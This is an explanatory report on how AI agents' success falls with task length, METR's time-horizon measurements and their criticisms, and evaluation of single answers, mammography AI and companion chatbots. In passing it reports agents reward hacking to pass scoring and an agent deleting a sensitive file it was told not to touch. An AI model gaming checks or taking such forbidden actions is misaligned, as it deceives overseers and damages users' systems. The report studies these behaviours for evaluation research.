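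A falling curve of this kind does not prove that the hazard rate falls within any one task. Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of two kinds of task at every length. Its chance of failing in each hour of work is always 50% on one kind and 5% on the other. Taken together, the tasks appear to have a failure rate of 27.5% in the first hour and only 5.5% in the eighth. The rate falls because almost all of the attempts that survive to the eighth hour are at the easier kind of task.

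Zhao proves the general point: the same curve can come from falling, constant or rising hazard rates, and no amount of data on single attempts can rule out a rising one. Repeated attempts help. If *P*₂(*t*) is the chance that two attempts at the same task of length *t* both succeed, then

*P*₂(*t*) = *S*(2^(1/*k*) × *t*)

If the hazard rate is constant, an AI system is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as it is to complete a two-hour task once, even if tasks vary in difficulty. If it is less likely to complete the two-hour task, the hazard rate is rising.

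When Zhao applied this to METR's runs, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard rate for all five leading models in the older dataset. Results from the newer dataset were less clear. Three of the five models that Zhao could test in the strictest way showed a rise, but none of ten models did when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate.

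The case for a declining hazard rate, or for any other simple pattern, is therefore weak. The half-life model remains a useful rough guide near the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, but it is a poor basis for promising 99% reliability.

### Steps that get harder in longer tasks

Models can do worse on the early steps of a long task than on the same steps in a short one, which is a weakness in Zhao's method because it assumes the steps are equally easy in both. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a model multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it had to continue to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on the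 first 48 steps fell by 32 percentage points when the problem was extended to 96 steps.

Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the extra input was only 144 tokens, far less than people usually mean by a long context. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway result and asked for the second half as a separate problem, its error rate returned to that of a short problem. The study tested two small models on arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. Still, the result shows that a model can get worse at a step it can otherwise do just because the step is part of a longer task.

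HORIZON, a benchmark by Wang, Bai and colleagues, uses more realistic tasks. Its more than 700 tasks cover websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps that no agent could skip or by combining several tasks into one, and collected over 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success held steady or slipped gradually as they added the first few subtasks, then fell sharply, very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases. On the robot tasks, success fell steeply from the start.

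If each subtask takes the same number of steps, *p*^*n* predicts that every added subtask removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, so the biggest losses come first. HORIZON instead shows a plateau followed by a collapse, which suggests either that later subtasks involve more steps or that the steps get harder. HORIZON cannot fully separate these two explanations, because each added subtask brings new demands as well as length.

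Some errors seem specific to long runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that was told not to touch sensitive system files but later ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. Early in its run, another agent built a database table that wrongly included deleted records, so every later analysis that used the table produced figures that were too high. They report that planning errors and forgotten constraints become more prominent as tasks get longer. An AI model classified the failures, and its classifications agreed well with a human's on a sample of 40.

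Mittal's results include both smooth declines and collapses. The *p*^*n* curve was the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the only task where agents chose their own actions, they used a tool to follow a hidden chain, revealing one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with 16. Under *p*^*n*, its success rate at eight links implies 76% at 16. The percentages are consistent with only about 15 attempts per length, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 76% and 13%. All nine models are well behind today's best.

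Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for an agent. Khanal and colleagues gave ten open models tasks that would take people anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours, and measured how much of each task the models completed. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A plausible reason is that an agent can often process a large file with the same few commands as a small one, so a task can take a person longer without adding dependent steps for the agent.

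### Rival explanations

Success could also fall because long tasks fill up the model's context, rather than because mistakes accumulate. Mittal tested this by giving models the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all at once in a single prompt. Success fell at about the same rate with the full history as with the single prompt, and faster with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The experiment shows that crude shortening can backfire, but it is weaker evidence that long contexts are harmless, because shortening the history may also have removed information the model needed. Zhao's result with the longer lists suggests that even a little extra material can hurt performance if the model has to find the right item in it.

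Success may also fall because long tasks require abilities that short ones do not. A week-long project requires more judgement than a ten-minute fix and is more likely to need specialist knowledge. The agent must also budget its time and abandon approaches that are not working. Developers have probably trained models on far more short tasks than long ones, since short tasks are cheaper to create and run, and this would leave these abilities underdeveloped.

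Some failures have little to do with the model. In the failure logs that Wang, Wen and colleagues used, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and crashed the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs by one system. In 25 of those runs, the software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Human reviewers had blamed most of these failures on another agent, usually the one browsing the web. A longer run makes more requests, so it has more chances to hit a fault like this, however good the model is.

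METR's data suggest that an agent attempting the same task repeatedly tends to succeed every time or fail every time. This is evidence against random slips as the main cause of failure, since an agent prone to them would often fail a task once and complete it on the next attempt. The pattern is consistent with some tasks containing a step that the agent cannot do.

Even then, *p*^*n* can describe the average over many tasks, but *p* now means the share of steps that are within the agent's ability. A longer task is more likely to include a step that is not. The two interpretations can produce the same curve but call for different remedies. Trying again, or taking a vote among several attempts, helps against random slips but not when the agent gets a step wrong every time. Such a step needs a better model, a better tool or a person.

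Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks, but better data would at least rule out some candidates. Zhao recommends building tasks of different lengths that begin in the same way, and recording whether each run is still correct at fixed points instead of only at the end. Researchers could then distinguish agents that make mistakes at random, agents that always fail at the same place, and agents that do worse from the first step because the task is long.

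## Measuring how long a task an AI system can complete

Much of the evidence on how success falls with task length comes from METR, which also summarizes each AI system's results as a single figure, its *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the chart, and the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Many of the posts imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. How well the chart supports that claim depends on the data behind it.

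### From timed experts to a curve

METR starts with a suite of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. Most come from two existing benchmarks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and the rest are short software tasks. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks in the suite. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can.

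A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours, because √(1 × 4) = 2. An ordinary average would be two and a half hours, because slow attempts affect it more.

Next, METR's staff try out the AI model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main suite, with a limit on tokens and time. They use language models, keyword searches and manual review to look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Several human reviewers check the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

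The results are a list of passes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which is an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The term log₂(*h*/*t*) is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When the two are equal, the term is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of success. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 5 to 10 hours.

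Turning the formula round gives the task length at which the agent succeeds at any other rate *s*:

*t* = *h* × 2^(−ln(*s*/(1−*s*))/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6. That slope is realistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa, West and colleagues, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a slope of about 0.6. For 80% success, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, which shortens ten hours to about two. For 99% success, tasks must be 7.7 doublings shorter than ten hours, or about three minutes long. The table compares these lengths with those predicted by a constant failure rate.

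| Success rate | Task length on METR's curve | Task length with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 47 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 20% | 50 hours | 23 hours |

On METR's curve, the agent fails more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than it would with a constant failure rate. The 99% length also depends heavily on the curve's slope. With a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.6, the 80% length would rise from two hours to three, but the 99% length would nearly quadruple, to 11 minutes.

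For this reason among others, METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. An agent that fails 2% of the time will still pass 100 tasks in a row about 13% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on some kind of task, a tester would need to see about 300 independent successes with no failures.

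To calculate the uncertainty of each horizon, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families of related tasks, tasks within those families, and runs, then refits the curve to each sample. The spread of the resulting horizons gives a confidence interval. To get the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons over time. The line's slope gives the *doubling time*, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double.

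### Ten hours of whose work?

A ten-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert ten hours, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work on its own for that long. The agent may need far less time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Running for a long time also doesn't show that an agent has a long time horizon, because it could run all weekend without finishing a task that takes an expert one hour.

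A 50% success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes, tasks that it always fails, and tasks where the result varies from run to run. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it had put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent completed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore doesn't mean that the agent can reliably do half of all tasks of that length, or that it has an even chance on each one. A manager who gives such an agent a two-hour job would gain a lot by knowing which third it belongs to, but the time horizon alone doesn't show this.

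### The record from 2025 to November 2026

The 2025 paper covered models from 2019 onwards and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon was shorter but followed a similar trend. METR also tried a straight-line trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date, but the exponential trend fitted the data much better.

In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with the larger one described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks, many of which had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The first five rows below come from that revision, and the last comes from Cotra, who reported the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

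| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

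The revision shows how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Counting only models since 2024, it was 89 days. METR also changed its testing software, but comparisons on the same tasks showed that this made little difference. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested any model from before 2023, so the early part of that trend still relied on results from the old suite.

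AI systems soon became too capable for the new suite to measure well. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, she thought this was much too low. The suite included 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

A model that passes most of the longest tasks is hard to measure. To locate the 50% point, where the model fails as often as it succeeds, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Without enough of them, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and small changes in the results move the crossing a long way. That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind the original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours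 or less, and that it would have to build much longer ones. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), introduced the longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to The Information's account of the results, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

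A doubling time of 3.6 months means about tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months. Much of that acceleration was already visible in January, when METR found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the two. The task suites and periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no clear sign that growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

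### Tasks that call for judgement

The November tests also included open-ended tasks that no program can score. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. This method is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. METR wants to know whether AI can automate AI research, which involves many such decisions.

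Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Results on the first task are nevertheless improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the researchers set a higher standard for a test they would actually adopt. Either way, the best models seem to be close to the threshold on this task. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish, and there are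 too few tasks here to infer one with confidence.

### Criticisms and replies

A time horizon is specific to a kind of work. In an extreme case, the best chess programs beat any grandmaster, even one with hours to consider each move, but cannot write a line of code. Human time is therefore a poor measure of their ability at chess. Language models are much more general, but their abilities are still uneven. METR compared horizons in several domains and found similar exponential growth but very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar growth is some evidence that the trend is not peculiar to software, but a ten-hour horizon in software does not imply that a model can complete a ten-hour job in law or accounting.

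Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and clear success criteria, and they don't require the agent to deal with other people. METR acknowledges this. In its original paper, agents performed much worse on "messier", less structured tasks, and in later work their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work at OpenAI and Google are dozens of times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart. The open-ended tasks in the November tests partly address this criticism. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not surprised that models fell short on them, welcomed the change but said much more work is needed.

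*How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its model's score without making the model better at work in general. The original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises. Developers were already training models on these skills for commercial reasons, and a company that wanted a higher score could buy more training data of the same kind.

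With the larger task suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR also keeps tasks private and will test an open model only through a provider that does not retain the data. This makes it harder for developers to train on the exact problems, but they can still train on similar ones. The chart may therefore track progress fairly well on the work that companies have chosen to improve, but less well on other work.

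The human times are another weak point, especially for the longest tasks. In the January suite, METR estimated most of the times for those tasks instead of measuring them, and according to Faisal, most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. Even a measured time may come from only a few people, but the standard analysis treats it as exact and ignores failed attempts.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because faster people are more likely to finish a hard task, so counting only those who finish makes the task look shorter. If all the human times were off by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor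 of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation, because it depends only on ratios. If every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon also doubles, so the line on METR's chart moves up but gets no steeper. An error changes the trend only if it grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler identifies one such error that the available data cannot rule out. METR may have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If it did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional, and the chart would understate recent growth.

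Another problem is that METR's formula assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and let the curve relating human time to difficulty bend to fit the data. The paper analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with item-response theory, a method also used in many school examinations, which estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the systems together.

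The result was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version also predicted results better on data not used to fit it.

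GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so much of the growth between them fell in the range where the horizon is easier to double. Doubling times measured from 2023 therefore probably make progress look somewhat faster than a better scale would. Later doublings, from one hour upwards, are more comparable with one another. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty for AI, especially as suites expand to longer tasks. The November report by Kinniment and colleagues includes an appendix of time horizon diagnostics and a section of robustness checks.

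These criticisms weaken the individual horizon estimates more than the trend. A claim that a model has a horizon of exactly 40 hours deserves little confidence, since the human times alone could make it wrong by a factor of two. The finding that horizons on software tasks have grown several-fold a year is much better established, because it holds up with different tasks, human times and testing software.

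### The price of longer tests

Every stage of the method becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. Having two people attempt each of 30 one-hour tasks takes 60 hours of paid skilled work. With 40-hour tasks, the total is 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, and that assumes nobody fails. Under METR's method, a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one but adds nothing to the average. Testers are therefore likely to keep estimating, rather than measuring, how long people take on the longest tasks, even though these times have the most influence on the scores of the best models.

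*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that in 2024 many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost a hundred thousand dollars to create. Costs have kept rising since then because a benchmark can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities only while the model still fails much of it. As AI improves, each new benchmark has to be harder and stays useful for less time.

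Running the agents takes time as well. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but METR usually needs at least one to two weeks. The testing software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious runs. Staff must also check that the agent had enough tokens, because the results don't distinguish an agent that ran out of tokens from one that lacks the ability. Longer tasks make these problems worse, since one fault can waste days of an agent's work and reviewers have longer action records to read.

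Grading also becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. A few automatic tests can check a single bug fix fairly well, but a week's work on a large program can pass its tests and still be wrong or useless in many more ways. Suppose an agent completes 30% of 40-hour tasks, and the automatic tests wrongly pass 30% of its failures. Its apparent success rate is 30% plus 30% of the remaining 70%, or 51%. The agent would seem to have a 50% horizon of more than 40 hours when its real horizon is well below that. People could grade the work more carefully, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree about quality.

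One remedy is to build a long task out of stages that a program can check separately, so that the grader does not have to judge everything from the final result. Huang and colleagues built terminal tasks in linked stages, which shows that this can work. Tests at each stage also show where a run went wrong. But a designer can write such tests only for stages whose correct result is known or easy to recognise. The method can make verifiable tasks much longer, but it does not make them more like choosing a research direction.

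When no suitable test exists, developers have relied on people's judgment. Anthropic surveyed its own researchers to decide whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said it could not. Daily users of a model know things about it that no benchmark measures. However, such a survey has no fixed tasks, and the answers depend on what each respondent expects of a junior colleague. This makes it a weak substitute for measurement, but it is hardest to replace for the longest and least verifiable work.

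## Single-response tasks and question answering

Short tasks are much easier to test than week-long ones, because a grader has only one answer to check. They also cover much of what people ask AI systems to do. Single-response tasks include explaining a tax form, summarizing search results, translating an email, suggesting the next line of code and marking a suspicious patch on one medical image. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which the largest categories were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). These categories describe the subject of a request rather than its length, but a recipe or a rewritten paragraph usually takes one reply.

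Some of these answers are much easier to judge than others. A programmer can read a suggested line of code and reject it with a keystroke, but someone who needs a translation usually cannot read the original to check it. The reader of a search summary can check it against the source pages, but this takes some of the time the summary was meant to save.

### Answer keys, rubrics and calibration

The simplest way to score answers is with an answer key. A program compares the model's choice or short answer with the correct one, which is cheap and consistent but works only for questions with one agreed answer. For advice or an essay, experts can write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each. A rubric for the painkiller question might award points for warning that ibuprofen can interfere with some blood-pressure drugs, and deduct them for recommending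 an unsafe dose. Doctors or another language model then mark the answers. A rubric can still miss a fault its writers did not foresee.

Calibration is how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them should be right. One common measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

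Here *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but gets only 60% right has a calibration error of 30 percentage points. An inaccurate model can be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low. Good calibration helps readers decide which answers to check.

Ordinary scoring encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and no answer scores zero. A guess that has probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

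### A hard exam and an easy one

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level academic questions that test specialist knowledge and reasoning. Each question has one verifiable answer that a quick internet search will not find. When the benchmark came out, the leading models were inaccurate and poorly calibrated on it. In August 2026, the *Humanity's Last Exam* results page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%.

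Even this simple score may include answers from more than one model, because Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its full set of tests in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly on scientific questions from exams like this one. The score may understate what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards, but it is a fair measure of what the public can use.

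Models can also fail questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four closely related versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and could solve every family when given four attempts. On average, though, they answered every version correctly on every attempt in only 85.8% of families. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model could solve and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

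If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy that attempted four versions of a question four times each would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time, so the best models' mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. Pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers. These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. But they show that one correct answer is weak evidence that a model will answer a similar question correctly.

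Exams also leave out much of the work around an answer, because the question is clear and the examiner already knows what the reply should be. A patient may forget to mention a second drug and has no answer key to check the reply against. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, which are broader than exam questions. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

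### Reading mammograms in Sweden

Researchers can test software that reads breast X-rays in much the same way as they test a model on exam questions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with human readers on 115,973 cases. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests instead of 5.5%. That is about two more cancers and ten more recalls per 1,000 women. Such a comparison cannot show how radiologists behave once they work with the software.

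*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) describes a Swedish trial that tested the whole workflow. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas for them.

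The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. The table combines the trial's results with the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
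| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers over two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its goal of showing that interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although ecancer presents it as a reduction achieved by the AI. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). An earlier analysis of the trial found that the AI-supported workflow cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

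Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, a difference that the sensitivity figures don't show. Two random groups of this size should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Some of the additional ones might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is good evidence that the workflow finds more cancers, but it doesn't show how many women benefit from the earlier diagnosis. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants to follow the women through further screening rounds, which should help to answer this.

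Other hospitals may also get different results, because the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Reading a scan is a single-response task because no scan depends on the result of another, and a radiologist sees the AI's output before anyone acts on it. But the evidence about missed cancers took two years to arrive, as long as it takes for many much longer tasks. The AI's answer also affects how much checking it gets. A scan with a low risk score is read by one radiologist instead of two, so there is one fewer person to catch a mistake.

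### A long chain inside one answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, usually hidden from the user. This is still a single-response task, but each line of working can depend on the one before, so mistakes can build up as in any other chain. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 worked through chains of this kind when it did long sums in one answer.

Extra reasoning helps with some questions more than others. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 5 scored only half a percentage point higher at its highest reasoning setting than at the one below. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved results much less on pictures than on text and symbols, plausibly because a model that misreads a picture at the start then reasons carefully about the wrong scene.

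Nothing outside the model changes while it is reasoning, so discarding a bad answer wastes only time and computation. However, the user may find it hard to recognise a bad answer without seeing the steps. If the answer is a bare number, the user may have to redo the calculation. A complete proof or a short program is easier to check, because the user doesn't need to know how the model found it. For a supervisor, it therefore matters more that the answer can be checked on its own than how many hidden steps produced it.

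Many chat assistants also search the web or run code before they reply. A model that uses the results of one search to choose the next is doing a chained task, even though the user still sees a single message. That message could come from the model's memory or from forty dependent searches, so a user who wants to know how far to trust it would need to see a record of the model's actions as well as the text.

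### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots fit the class less well. Each reply is short, and a user who finds it unhelpful can ignore it, but the more serious concern is the combined effect of thousands of replies over months, which nobody can judge from a single reply.

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), the survey used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries, so the 33% figure may not apply to young people in general.

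The correlation does not show that AI companions make people lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to seek them out, or something else, such as a difficult home life, may lead to both loneliness and companion use. Gallup's researchers acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish these explanations. A single survey also cannot show whether anyone became lonelier after months of use, so it cannot establish that the effects build up.

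*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults for a year. Its exploratory analysis found some evidence that chatbot use and loneliness each predict the other. More chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. Feeling less socially connected, on a broader measure, predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection.

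*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured that time, current chatbot use and final well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

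Experiments can settle the direction, although the existing ones are short. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companion apps can relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to daily chats with a companion or to word games and found no overall difference in loneliness. These results are compatible with harm over a year, because chats with a companion can comfort someone in the short term and still replace a friendship in the long run.

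Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away, randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and spent time with more people in person. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people with older accounts, but did not depend on how much they used AI each day. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

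Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of these users, and some of those who gave up AI began asking friends or colleagues for help instead. Ordinary question answering, and not only companionship, may therefore have gradual social effects. A developer can score a single reply with a rubric, but measuring how a year of replies affects a person requires following users for a year, preferably with a comparison group.

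## Chained tasks and software development

An agent asked to repair a program may take dozens of actions before its final message, and each depends on the results of the one before. Software is the best-documented kind of chained work, because companies keep records of what their coding agents do and tests quickly reveal many of the mistakes.

### One fault, from report to fix

In the earlier example, a website logs some customers out when they change their password. An agent might start by searching the code for the function that changes passwords, and at first see nothing wrong with it. The function ends all of the customer's sessions, so that a thief who knows the old password loses access, and then opens a new session for the browser in use.

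The agent then tries to reproduce the fault. It writes a test that logs in, changes the password and requests the account page. The test passes, meaning the simulated customer stays logged in. But the fault affects only some customers, so the agent checks the code for differences between them. It finds that people who tick "remember me" get a long-lived token, which their browser stores. The agent changes the test to tick the box, and the test fails.

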